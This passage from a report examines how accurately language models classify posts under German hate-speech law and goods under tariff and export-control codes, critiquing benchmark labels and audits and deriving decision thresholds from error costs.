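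In the same experiment, Qwen 2 recognised calls for violence fairly well when the prompt included definitions, with a kappa of 0.68. On incitement to hatred, neither of the two models tested scored above 0.05. Laypeople had also struggled with that question, so an agency will probably still need a lawyer to answer it, even if it automates the others.

### The Rulemapping study

Rulemapping is a commercial method in which a lawyer draws a legal provision as a tree of questions. German courts, law firms and agencies have used a version without AI for more than two decades. The version that von Cossel tested in May 2026 adds a language model. For each question at the end of a branch, the lawyer writes short notes based on court decisions and legal commentaries. The model reads the post and the notes and answers yes or no. Ordinary software then combines the answers according to the statute's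 "and" and "or" conditions, so the model never decides whether the post meets the full definition of the offence.

The person who built the tree for section 130(1) had experience modelling rules but had not specialised in this offence. The first draft took about three hours. Refining it on roughly 50 posts from outside the test set took another four or five.

Von Cossel compared the tree with two simpler methods. In the short prompt, she asked the model whether a post was punishable under section 130(1) and allowed only "yes" or "no". The long prompt contained the statute, the definitions and an explanation of how the elements combine, with instructions to work through the elements in order. The model then wrote a conclusion, which did not have to follow from its findings on each element.

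The test used the Legal Hate Speech Dataset. Von Cossel dropped the 132 posts on which the two laypeople disagreed and treated their shared answer on the other 868 as correct. The table gives precision first and recall second.

| Model | Tree | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
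| GPT-o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

With the short prompt, the models caught nearly every punishable post, but about two-thirds of the posts they flagged were lawful. With the tree, the three best models missed between a tenth and a fifth of the punishable posts, and at least 80% of the posts they flagged were punishable. These rates imply that about 80 of the 868 posts were punishable. Mistral Large found about 71 of them with each method, but it also flagged roughly 130 lawful posts with the short prompt and only about 12 with the tree.

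Von Cossel's explanation is that models confuse what is offensive with what is illegal, which the paper calls "scope drift". Hate speech training datasets contain far more posts labelled as toxic than as criminal; in one German dataset the ratio is about nine to one. In the paper's best example, models given the simpler prompts often flagged posts about Holocaust denial, sometimes when a post merely mentioned the subject, although the task concerned subsection 1 and the ban on denial is in subsection 3. The water pollution test also supports this explanation.

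The long prompt contained the same law as the tree, so the gain did not come from more legal information. The tree adds a constraint, because the software cannot flag a post if the model answers "no" to the question about public peace. Part of the gain may come from strictness alone, since a system that needs several "yes" answers before it flags a post will flag fewer posts, whether or not it applies the law correctly. The simpler prompts returned only "yes" or "no", without a score, so the study does not show how much of the gain a higher threshold would have produced.

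### How well the result holds up

The precision of 0.86 would fall on ordinary social media, where punishable posts are much rarer than the 9% in this test. At a base rate of 1%, about the share of punishable posts among the abusive tweets in the dataset, the formula from the first section gives Mistral Large a precision of just under 40% inside the tree and about 5% with the short prompt. Even with the tree, most of the people flagged would have done nothing criminal under this provision.

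The 868 posts were also the easier ones, since von Cossel had removed those on which the laypeople disagreed. A second test used 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, nine of them punishable. GPT-4o had the best precision inside the tree at 0.62, with eight correct flags and five false ones. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of thirteen runs from about 36% to 82%, so this estimate is very rough. The comparison with the long prompt is firmer, because GPT-4o wrongly flagged 22 of the 93 lawful posts with that prompt, compared with five inside the tree.

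A single expert's labels are an unreliable standard. In *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with training in law or criminology which of 100 hateful posts could be prosecuted under Greek, Italian and UK law. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.19 for Greek law and a little over 0.4 for Italian and UK law. One post demanded mass deportation and added a slogan about building a wall. Two of the three saw no clear racial motive, while the third connected the slogan to the politics of the US–Mexico border and judged the post prosecutable. The German prosecutors agreed much more closely, but they came from one office and judged short invented texts.

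The reference labels of the main test are also puzzling. Zufall and colleagues counted 40 punishable posts in the whole dataset after a legal expert had settled the disagreements between the laypeople. Von Cossel's figures imply twice as many in a smaller set. The two studies must have derived their verdicts differently. Perhaps only one counted attacks on groups such as refugees, whom German law protects but the EU minimum does not. Anyone who wants to rely on the 0.86 should find out which posts make up the difference.

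Von Cossel acknowledges that the tree has its own weakness. Every required element needs a "yes", so one wrong "no" clears a punishable post, and nothing later in the process can correct it. If a model answers each of three required questions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it catches 0.95³, or 86%, of the punishable posts. At 90% per question, it catches 73%. Elements with alternatives joined by "or" have the opposite weakness, because one wrong "yes" is enough to satisfy them.

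This may be why some models failed when they used the tree. GPT-5 mini found 97% of the punishable posts with the short prompt but only 14% with the tree, which also led it to miss all nine in the expert sample. OSS 120B found half of the punishable posts in the main test with the tree, while DeepSeek V3 kept flagging lawful posts. An agency that validates a tree with one model therefore needs to repeat the test before switching to a cheaper one.

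Von Cossel works for a Max Planck Institute and for the Rulemapping Group, the company behind the method, and the experiments used the company's software. The paper discloses this, and von Cossel has published every model's answers so that others can check the scores. The long prompt contained the same legal material as the tree, but the paper doesn't mention any tuning of that prompt on the 50 practice posts. A test by someone with no stake in the product would be stronger evidence.

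### Tests by other teams

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested the general idea in October 2026, though not Rulemapping itself. They gave ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, posts from four English hate speech datasets, each with its own definition of hate speech. Each model was tested under two conditions and saw the definition in both. In one, it answered a single question. In the other, it answered two or three, such as whether the post targeted a group and whether it was abusive, and a fixed rule combined the answers.

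Splitting the definition into separate questions significantly improved results in 20% of the comparisons and worsened them in about 37%. GPT-6 Sol scored almost the same either way on three datasets and worse with separate questions on the fourth. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller related model, scored worse with separate questions on all four.

These results suggest that more questions don't necessarily mean more accuracy. They don't directly contradict the Rulemapping study, because the definitions came from researchers rather than a statute. "Abuse of a protected group" is close to what most people already mean by hate speech, so the models' existing idea of it needed little correction. Section 130 departs from the everyday idea, especially on public peace, so a separate question with a lawyer's notes may help more there. The October study also took its questions from the datasets' documentation,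 without hours of refinement on practice posts.

GermEval is a competition in which research teams build classifiers for the same texts. Its 2026 tasks included detecting other German offences, namely insult and defamation under sections 185 to 187 of the Criminal Code, according to the KONVENS conference page *Workshops, GermEval, Tutorials*. Section 185 covers expressions of contempt, section 186 damaging factual claims that nobody can show to be true, and section 187 such claims when the speaker knows they are false. The organisers supplied 3,263 labelled tweets from a right-wing extremist network, about 13% of them criminally relevant, and withheld the labels of another 577 for the final test.

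The labels follow a scheme of six questions that Zufall and two colleagues had published in 2019:

1. Does the post target a living person or a specific group?
2. Is it disparaging?
3. Is it a factual claim or an opinion?
4. If it is an opinion, is it an insult so extreme that free speech does not protect it?
5. Does it contribute to a matter of public interest?
6. Does it go beyond plausible criticism, mainly in order to offend?

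The assessment stops at the third question if the post makes a factual claim, because a court would need evidence about whether the claim was true. The scheme sorts the elements of the offence as the previous section recommends and leaves out the truth of the claim, which can't be determined from text.

Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, used the task to test how much law a prompt should contain. They scored their systems with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for punishable and lawful posts. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and averaging it over both groups means a model cannot score well by always answering "no". Averaged over four openly available models, the score was 0.53 when the prompt gave only the numbers and titles of the sections, 0.57 with a description of the offence, 0.56 with all six questions in one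 prompt, and 0.59 with a separate prompt for each question.

Legal knowledge in the prompt helped on average, whereas Ludwig and colleagues had found little benefit from it. GPT-5.5 improved most, from 0.44 with the titles alone to 0.72 with separate questions, but the researchers had also added example posts to the prompt for the second score. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. The strongest of the four models, Gemma-4 26B, did slightly better when it saw all the questions together than when it answered them separately.

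The prompted models were still unreliable. Even in their best settings, the four models missed between 26% and 57% of the criminally relevant posts, and most of their flags were wrong. Gnadt and colleagues recommend using them to sort posts for human review and advise against letting them decide. They also point out that German prosecutors usually act on an insult only if the victim requests prosecution, but pursue incitement to hatred on their own initiative, so there is less reason to scan the internet for insults than for incitement.

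The winning system, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), classified each tweet in one step. Steigerwald and colleagues trained language models further on the labelled tweets and had nine of them vote. The system scored 0.83 on the final test, against 0.74 for the best entry by Gnadt and colleagues, which also used a model with further training. For every model Steigerwald and colleagues tried, further training beat the best prompt they found. An agency with a few thousand labelled examples may therefore get more accuracy from training than from careful questions.

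Both teams warn that the result may not carry over to other data. All the tweets come from one network and resemble each other so closely that copying the label of the most similar known tweet scored 0.64. A change in the law would also require new labels and training, whereas someone using a decision tree could edit one question.

### The record for each element

Nine votes show an official how divided the models were about a tweet, but not whether the doubt concerned the target, the insult or the public interest. A system built from questions records which of these was in doubt. For the post about wiping out Germans, a prosecutor would see that the model found a call for violence and a protected group, but cleared the post on public peace. A prosecutor who reads the law differently would need to check only that last answer to reopen the case.

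If the record shows that reviewers keep overturning the answer to the same question, the lawyer who maintains the tree knows which notes to rewrite. When a court gives a new ruling on public peace, the lawyer updates the notes for that question and can list the earlier cases in which that question decided the outcome. Customs tools that choose a tariff code in stages offer similar checkpoints. A platform could also use such a record when a user appeals the removal of a post.

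With the long prompt, the model also writes out an assessment of each element, but its verdict can contradict those assessments. Ludwig and colleagues found similar contradictions between separate prompts. In 60% of cases, Command R+ classified a post as both protected speech and punishable, or as neither. In a tree, the software prevents any mismatch between the answers and the verdict.

Breaking the offence into questions does not guarantee that the answers are right. A model could clear the same post by wrongly answering that the law does not protect Germans. Its verdict would match von Cossel's, but the record would give readers the wrong reason for it. Written reasons can also be wrong when the verdict is right. Korre and colleagues describe an earlier project on Canadian law in which the models scored well but gave explanations without coherent reasoning.

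Von Cossel scored only the final verdicts and left the quality of the models' reasoning to future work. The dataset already contains labels for 15 separate elements, so much of that reasoning could be tested with little extra work. Nobody has labelled public peace, however, so an agency that wants to rely on the record would need a lawyer to label that element on a sample of its own posts, and would then have to score the model on each question separately.

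## Measuring accuracy when experts disagree: customs classification

The hate speech tests relied on labels from laypeople or a few experts. Customs law provides more reliable labels, because customs authorities publish rulings that assign a tariff code to a particular product. Researchers have tested AI models against such rulings and against codes chosen by trade professionals. The best scores for six-digit codes on the two main benchmarks are below 65%. Some of the error comes from the benchmarks' own answers, since people who know the rules well can still choose different codes.

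### How goods are classified

Every traded product needs a code from the Harmonized System (HS). The code determines the duty, whether anti-dumping charges apply, and sometimes whether the importer needs a permit. A wrong code can lead to a bill for unpaid duty, a held shipment or a civil penalty.

The system is a tree in which the first two digits of a code give the chapter, the first four the heading, and all six the subheading. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, count 96 chapters, 1,228 headings and 5,612 subheadings. For example, chapter 39 covers plastics, heading 39.19 covers self-adhesive film and other flat shapes of plastic, and subheading 3919.90 covers those that are not in narrow rolls. American codes add four digits to these six.

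Besides the headings, the law includes legal notes to the sections and chapters, which define terms, give some features priority over others, and send goods from one chapter to another. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3D-printer filament made of PLA, a plastic. Subheading 3907.70 names PLA, but only as a raw material. Chapter 39 puts form before material, so filament 1.75 mm thick belongs in heading 39.16, which covers plastic monofilament. The World Customs Organization (WCO), which maintains the system, also publishes Explanatory Notes as guidance on what each heading covers.

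Six General Interpretive Rules set out how to use these texts.

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Classifies goods by the wording of the headings and the legal notes |
| 2 | Extends headings to incomplete or unassembled goods, and to mixtures of materials |
| 3(a) | Prefers the most specific heading when several apply |
| 3(b) | Classifies mixtures and sets by the component that gives them their essential character, if 3(a) does not settle the matter |
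| 3(c) | Chooses the heading that comes last in numerical order, if 3(b) fails too |
| 4 | Places goods that fit no heading with the goods they most resemble |
| 5 | Covers cases and packaging |
| 6 | Applies the same rules again to choose a subheading |

An official applies the preference for specific headings only after finding that the product falls under more than one heading.

In *The tariff classification of plastic screen protectors from China* (2010), US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified a pack containing two iPhone screen protectors and a wiping cloth. CBP treated the pack as a set because its contents belonged to different headings, met one need together, and were ready for sale without repacking. It found that the protectors gave the set its essential character, so their code covered the cloth as well. That choice was easy, but in harder cases officials can consider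 each component's bulk, quantity, weight, value or role in the use of the product, and these factors may favor different components.

### A self-adhesive film for phone screens

Zhang and Zhuang's team includes researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and officials from two Shanghai offices of China's customs administration. In May 2026, they described a system in which a language model classifies goods in six fixed stages. Their worked example is a real online listing for a pack of 50 phone screen films made of thermoplastic polyurethane, a flexible plastic.

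1. The model extracts the material, form and use of the product, and sets aside marketing terms such as "matte".
2. Search software retrieves about 40 possible headings, including several for plastic film and one for telephone parts.
3. The model reads only the wording of these headings and keeps about ten. They include 39.19 for self-adhesive flat shapes, 39.20 for other plastic film, and 39.26 for other articles of plastics.
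4. The model reads the relevant legal notes and narrows the list to three headings. It puts 39.19 first because that heading names self-adhesive film specifically, whereas 39.26 is a catch-all.
5. The model chooses a subheading. Subheading 3919.10 covers rolls up to 20 cm wide, and the film is not in a roll, so the answer is 3919.90.
6. The model lists its three best codes, with arguments for and against each and quotations from the notes.

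According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that has to answer in one step often puts self-adhesive plastic film under 3926.90, a catch-all subheading. It identifies the film as plastic but misses the heading that lists self-adhesive film. They present this as a typical mistake.

However, British and American officials have given similar products that code. In February 2026, HMRC, the UK tax authority, placed a plastic phone screen protector with an adhesive layer in 3926.90, even though it listed "self-adhesive" among the product's keywords (*Information for ruling 600014679*, 2026). It had chosen the same subheading for a plastic tablet protector in 2023 (*Information for ruling 600009372*, 2023). HMRC did not explain in either ruling why heading 39.19 does not apply.

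CBP explained in 2010 why it classified the iPhone protectors in 3926.90. The Explanatory Note limits heading 39.19 to shapes that are permanently tacky and stick firmly to a variety of surfaces under finger pressure alone. The protectors stuck only lightly, and only to a dust-free screen straight after the buyer removed the backing. In *The tariff classification of “CD Audio Guardz” damage protection film* (1999), CBP had classified another protective film in 3919.90. That film was also cut to its product's shape, and only a small area around the central hole was adhesive.

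Under CBP's reasoning, the film in the Chinese example belongs in 3919.90 if it sticks firmly and permanently, and otherwise in 3926.90. The preference for specific headings does not help choose between them, because a lightly adhesive film never falls under 39.19. The listing does not include how well the film sticks, so a careful classifier would ask for a sample, which CBP had when it ruled. Chinese officials may also interpret the heading more broadly than CBP does, since countries share the wording of the HS but issue their own rulings.

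A model that ignored the adhesive and chose 3926.90 could therefore give the right code for a bad reason. Zhang and colleagues recognise this danger in general. Following research on legal search tools, they distinguish whether an answer is correct from whether the cited authority supports it. Their system quotes the notes partly so that officials can check both.

Material can affect classification even more than adhesive does. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600010133* (2024) classified a tempered-glass phone protector under 7007.19, in the chapter for glass. A clear plastic protector does the same job and may be indistinguishable from a glass one in a photograph.

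### Scores against rulings and expert labels

In *ATLAS*, Yuvraj and Devarakonda (2025) built a benchmark from 18,731 CBP rulings covering 2,992 codes. They kept 200 rulings for the final test and used most of the others to train an existing open model, Llama 3.3. The other main benchmark, *HSCodeComp* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025), contains 632 products from online shopping listings, each with a ten-digit US code chosen by e-commerce specialists. The systems tested on it included agents, which can search for information and carry out several steps before answering.

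| Benchmark and date | System | Correct to six digits | Correct to ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, September 2025 | Llama 3.3 after training on rulings | 57.5% | 40.0% |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | GPT-5-Thinking | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 13.5% |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 26.5% | 2.5% |
| HSCodeComp, October 2025 | Best AI agent | – | 46.8% |
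| HSCodeComp, October 2025 | Human experts | – | 95.0% |
| HSCodeComp, May 2026 | Six-stage Chinese system with Qwen3.6-plus | 64.2% | – |

The 2025 models are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026, so their scores probably understate the accuracy an agency could achieve today. Qwen3.6-plus is a 2026 model, but neither benchmark seems to have a published score for the leading models of late 2026.

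On the ATLAS test, the trained model beat GPT-5 mainly on the last four digits of the code, which are specific to the United States. It got the first six digits right for 115 of the 200 products, against 111 for GPT-5, a difference that could easily be chance. When the first six digits were right, the trained model completed the code correctly 70% of the time and GPT-5 only 45%. Training on one country's rulings seems to have taught the model that country's subdivisions rather than the international rules. Because the test has only 200 products, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's ten-digit score is wide, from about 33% to 47%.

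Yuvraj and Devarakonda also report the average number of correct digits, which was 6.3 for the trained model and 5.6 for GPT-5. This figure can be misleading. For example, the codes 3919.90 and 3926.90 match in four of their six positions, but the last two digits have different meanings because they belong to different headings.

The rulings are official decisions, which makes them better labels than those in the hate speech tests. The product descriptions are less reliable. Yuvraj and Devarakonda gave each ruling, including the final code, to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, and asked it to write the description the importer would have started with. Because the prompt included the answer, the descriptions may contain exactly the facts that decided the case, such as a weak adhesive, which an ordinary invoice might omit. That would make the test too easy. But importers usually ask for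 a ruling when the code is in doubt, so the products are harder to classify than those in a typical shipment.

Similar rulings can also inflate a model's measured accuracy. CBP issued a second ruling on iPhone screen protectors in 2011, for sheets the same size as those in the 2010 ruling but without an adhesive. Yuvraj and Devarakonda chose their test rulings at random, so a test product may be nearly identical to one in the training data. Newer models may also have been exposed to the public rulings during their original training. An agency can reduce both risks by testing a model on rulings issued after its training ended and by removing close matches.

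Kim and colleagues had a more basic problem with labels. Their 23,355 cargo descriptions came from a container terminal in Busan, South Korea, that does not receive the HS codes of its containers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash generate codes and treated these as correct. Their best model scored 71.61% at six digits, but this measures how often it matched Gemini's codes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model from the same family, matched only 31% of the official codes in the ATLAS test. These figures can't be combined into an estimate of accuracy because the two tests are too different.

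Language models sometimes produce codes that do not exist, and the Busan study is more useful on this problem. Kim and colleagues prevented it by letting the model choose only digits that continue a real code, so that after 3919 the next digit must be 1 or 9. Small models trained with this restriction matched Gemini's six-digit codes 63% of the time on average, compared with 28% for those trained to pick from a single list of codes. *HSGraphAgent* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly confines a model to legally valid paths through the tariff, and also encodes the notes that exclude goods from a heading. Ensuring that a code exists does not help classify the screen film, because both candidate codes are real.

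### Where the Chinese system differed from its answer key

The Chinese system's first choice matched the HSCodeComp label at six digits for 406 of the 632 products (64.2%) and at four digits for 75.0%. The label was among its three suggestions for 78.3% of products at six digits and 91.5% at four.

Because the stages are fixed, Zhang and colleagues could trace the stage at which the system departed from the labeled heading. The system's first choice differed from the label for 158 products. In 35 of these cases, the initial search never found the labeled heading. In 102 cases, that heading was still a candidate after the model had read the legal notes, but the model ranked another above it. Better search software would not fix those 102 cases, because either the model misapplied a rule or the label was wrong or open to argument.

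Zhang and colleagues did not test Qwen3.6-plus without the six stages, so the study does not show that the stages improve accuracy. They did run the stages with a smaller model from the same family, which gave the same six-digit code as Qwen3.6-plus for 77.4% of products. They take this as evidence that the system does not depend on one powerful model, but the smaller model chose a different code for 143 products, and two models can agree on a wrong code.

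Zhang and colleagues examined each of the 226 mismatches to find out how many were the system's errors. A different language model first compared the two codes with the legal notes and Explanatory Notes. A human expert with customs training then confirmed or overruled its assessment.

| Expert's finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System's code better supported | 96 | Loose pearls labelled as finished jewellery |
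| Label better supported | 34 | The PLA filament, which the system classified as raw PLA |
| Arguable | 83 | An HDMI cable, which countries classify differently |
| Faulty description or label | 13 | Denim jeans labelled as knitted |
| Total | 226 | |

If the expert was right, the system was clearly wrong in only 15% of the cases that the benchmark counted as errors. One of these clear errors was its classification of the PLA filament, which Zhang and colleagues use as an example to explain why models need the chapter notes.

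They then recalculated the system's accuracy, counting the 96 cases in its favour and the 13 faulty ones as correct, and reported about 85.8%. Their own counts give a lower figure:

(406 + 96 + 13) / 632 = 515 / 632 = 81.5%

Adding the 83 arguable cases gives 94.6%, not the reported 96.2%. Removing the 13 faulty products would also make more sense than counting them as correct, since a test item with a contradictory description cannot show that a code is correct. That leaves 502 correct answers out of 619, or 81.1%.

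Even this lower figure depends on an audit that favoured the system. Zhang and colleagues examined only the mismatches, which could only raise the score. They did not check the 406 products on which the system and the label agreed, although both could have been wrong. If 5% of those shared codes (about 20 products) were wrong, the score would fall from 81.5% to about 78%. The people who built the system also ran the audit, and the expert saw another model's opinion before giving a verdict, which creates a risk of automation bias.

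The screen film is one of the 96 cases decided in the system's favour. The benchmark follows the American tariff, and its label for the film was 3926.90, the subheading that CBP chose for lightly adhesive protectors. The audit was likely to overlook CBP's choice, because Zhang and colleagues told the reviewing model to rely on the text of the rules, not on similar cases. A customs broker would look for similar cases early on. Without knowing how well the film sticks, the expert could have called the case arguable but had little basis for deciding it in the system's favour.

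The audit also contains mistakes in the other direction. Zhang and colleagues published five examples in which the expert supposedly preferred the label, but in two of them the written reason supports the system's choice. For a bicycle padlock, the label was 8301.40, the subheading for other locks, and the system chose 8301.10. The audit counts this as an error by the system, even though the reason it gives is that 8301.10 specifically names padlocks. The reason given for a wire-mesh basket also supports the system's choice. Zhang and colleagues call the audit preliminary and invite others to review it, and these examples suggest that a second reviewer would change some of the counts.

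The audit is also hard to reconcile with the human score on the same benchmark. If 96 of the 632 labels were wrong, an expert who classified every product correctly would match at most 85% of them. But Yang and colleagues report that human experts matched 95.0% at ten digits, where matching is harder. The audit may have overcounted errors, or the tested experts may have had the same habits as the people who wrote the labels. In that case, the 95.0% partly measures agreement among professionals who classify in the same way. An agency should not read that figure as the share of codes that a customs authority would accept.

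### Designing a test that allows for disagreement

The screen film and the padlock show two faults in an answer key that need different remedies. Somebody made a mistake on the padlock that a second reader would probably catch. But qualified people can reach different codes for the film in good faith, and extra readers may only confirm that they disagree.

For the first problem, at least two experts should classify each product without seeing each other's answers or knowing which code came from the model. An agency can then measure their agreement with kappa, as in the hate speech studies, and ask a third expert to resolve the differences. The reviewers also need to check a sample of the products on which the model and the existing label agree. Otherwise they will correct only the label errors that lower the model's measured accuracy.

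The second problem needs an authority to settle it. A binding ruling from a country's customs service determines which code an agency there should treat as correct, even if experts elsewhere disagree. The label should record the country and the date, because rulings expire and tariffs change. HMRC's 2026 ruling on the screen protector, for example, lasts until February 2029. If an important type of product in the test has no ruling, the agency can ask its classification office to choose a code before anyone sees the model's answer.

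Some products will still have no settled code. For each of these, the answer key should list every defensible code and mark the product as arguable. The key also needs a separate label for descriptions that omit a decisive fact, such as how strong an adhesive is. A model should get credit for requesting the missing fact, because a test that accepts only a code rewards guessing.

Adding an arguable class produces three figures instead of one. If the Chinese audit were reliable and all the unchecked matches were correct, the system would be right on 81% of the usable products, wrong on about 5%, and arguable on 13%. A buyer could then compare two systems on their clear errors. With a single score, one system could appear better only because its answers matched the labellers' preferences in doubtful cases.

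Some errors also matter more than others. One HSCodeComp product is a strong anaesthetic cream for tattooing, which the benchmark labelled as a cosmetic and the Chinese system classified as a medicine. The wrong choice could affect which permits the importer needs. Confusing two codes that have the same duty and no permit rules may have no practical effect. Tests should therefore report errors by consequence as well as by the number of correct digits.

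The same distinction is useful when an agency looks for importers who evade duty. If a model assigns a different tariff code from the one declared, the importer may have lied, made a mistake, or chosen a different defensible code. In the Chinese audit, 37% of the mismatches were arguable. Those labels came from benchmark specialists, not importers, so the proportion in real declarations may differ. Still, an agency that treated every mismatch as suspicious would investigate many importers over open legal questions.

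### Who may classify

In the United States, a company that classifies goods for other people's import declarations generally needs a customs broker's licence. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) applied this rule to AI in ruling HQ H350722 of 16 January 2026. The case concerned an unnamed, unlicensed foreign company whose online platform connected importers with licensed brokers. Importers could enter a product's name, material and intended use, and an AI tool would suggest tariff codes.

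According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, CBP allowed the company to suggest codes of up to six digits, because CBP regards these as general information separate from any actual import. CBP did not allow it to suggest eight- or ten-digit codes to customers who had hired a broker through the platform. Doing so would direct the customer and the broker on how to complete the import declaration, which is work for a licensed broker.

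Lawyers describe the limit slightly differently. Finn (2026) reports in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* that a tool may remain lawful if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from any broker service, and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Diaz and Pirson (2026) present six digits as the limit for unlicensed companies generally in *Even AI Needs a License*, and conclude that AI cannot replace American brokers. This conclusion goes further than the ruling, which restricts what an unlicensed company may do for others, and nothing in their account would stop a licensed broker from using the same tool.

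The six-digit limit makes sense as a rule about who prepares official documents, since American duty rates depend on the longer codes, but it is a poor guide to where legal judgement is needed. The dispute over the screen film is entirely within the first six digits, as was every mismatch in the Chinese audit. If an unlicensed tool suggests the wrong heading and the broker accepts it, the broker can only choose among that heading's subdivisions. GPT-5 got the first six digits wrong for 44.5% of the products in the ATLAS test, so a lawful suggestion from a similar model would still need a proper check.

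The platform also scanned shipping papers and copied details into the import declaration. CBP was stricter about this tool, and held that the company needed a licence because it was deciding which data belonged in an official filing. An unlicensed company may therefore offer an opinion on a difficult heading but may not copy a quantity from an invoice into the declaration.

### What customs authorities use

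CBP's publicly reported uses of AI are mostly for screening shipments and companies to find those that deserve a closer look. According to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Customs Ramps Up AI Investment in Push to Sharpen Enforcement*, the agency has worked since 2023 with Altana, whose software maps supply chains, to find goods that may involve forced labour. In 2026 it announced a two-year partnership with Tru Identity, a company that automates trade compliance, to learn about screening tools that capture product information missing from a normal import declaration. Neither arrangement, as described there, lets a model assign the final tariff code.

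In the terms of the first section, these tools rank or filter, and an importer may not learn that a model played any part.

The same article reports that CBP recovered about $35 billion in the 2025 fiscal year by adjusting importers' bills after reviewing their declarations, up from $667.6 million the year before. These figures do not measure how much AI contributed. US tariffs and enforcement also increased over the same period, so the same mistake in a declaration could cost an importer far more than before.

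Janet Labuda, a customs consultant at the shipping company Maersk, has told clients who distrust AI that customs uses the same data and analytics, so they are at least "on the same sheet of music". This gives importers a practical reason to use the tool, since a code that the agency's software also produces may attract fewer questions. But the match is weaker evidence that the code is right. If both sides use the same model, they will share its mistakes, and the official review will no longer be an independent check. The Busan study had a similar weakness, since its models scored well by reproducing Gemini's answers.

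Other authorities have helped develop classification tools. South Korea's customs service worked on one that retrieves past rulings for its officers (discussed in a later section on human review), and the WCO has its own prototype. Zhang and colleagues describe the Chinese system as production-grade and report several production releases, but they do not say whether customs officers use it or what happens to its suggestions. An agency considering such a system should ask for its record in use, including how often officers changed the code and whether later reviews upheld the changes.

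### Export control codes

Exporters face a similar task with a different list. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls goods that have both civilian and military uses. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, made up of a digit for the category, a letter for the product group and three more digits. The classification helps determine whether an exporter needs a licence.

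In August 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, a small test of whether a language model could do this work. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 some example questions and a tool for looking up federal regulations. The model combined the control list with definitions from another part of the regulations and converted units correctly. It recognised an Nvidia AI accelerator board from an image alone, and it correctly classified a chipmaking machine from its name even though the researcher had mistyped the model number.

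These answers show that the model can carry out the necessary steps at least some of the time, but not how often it would fail. A model that answers ten questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. With *n* correct answers and no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 300 correct answers to show that the error rate is below 1%, and that result applies only to questions like those in the test.

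The IAPS questions were probably easier than real cases. In one answer, the model pointed out that the figures in the description matched the limits in a particular control entry. Anyone who writes a question with the answer in mind may include only the measurements the rule mentions, which is also a risk with the descriptions in ATLAS. A manufacturer's data sheet contains many irrelevant figures and may omit the important one. IAPS recommends a larger test with data sheets, letters about the intended use, unusual products, and models from several companies. Officers already know the codes for products they see regularly, so the model would be most useful on rare or ambiguous items.

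IAPS wants BIS to run this test as a pilot. US government policy would normally treat export classification as a high-impact use of AI and impose extra requirements, but a pilot can qualify for an exemption. In its brief, IAPS sets the acceptable number of errors at zero. It argues that checking a classification takes as much work as making one (see the section on human review), so a model must be at least as reliable as a licensing officer. Zero errors is a stricter standard than that unless officers never make mistakes, which BIS could test by having several officers classify the same items independently. Where the officers disagree, BIS would have to issue a ruling before it could count the model's answer as an error.

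## Setting the threshold when an error can lead to prosecution

An agency could use a test like the one IAPS proposes to measure how often its classifier is wrong. It would still have to choose a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does. Wrongly opening a parcel wastes a few minutes, while someone wrongly charged can lose their job even if a court later acquits them. A score high enough to justify opening a parcel may therefore be far too low to justify a charge.

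### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the probability that an item is unlawful. Let *C*<sub>FP</sub> be the cost of acting against a lawful item (a false positive) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of leaving an unlawful one alone (a false negative). If the official acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>, because acting is a mistake only if the item is lawful. If the official does nothing, the expected cost is *pC*<sub>FN</sub>. Acting is cheaper when

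*pC*<sub>FN</sub> > (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>FP</sub>

which rearranges to

*p* > *C*<sub>FP</sub> / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule for classifiers, which is to choose the category with the lowest expected cost. Legal scholars have applied the same reasoning to trials since the late 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. In two examples from *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014), it falls to 33% if a miss is twice as costly as a false alarm and rises to 75% if a false alarm is three times as costly as a miss.

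The best-known ratio in criminal law comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

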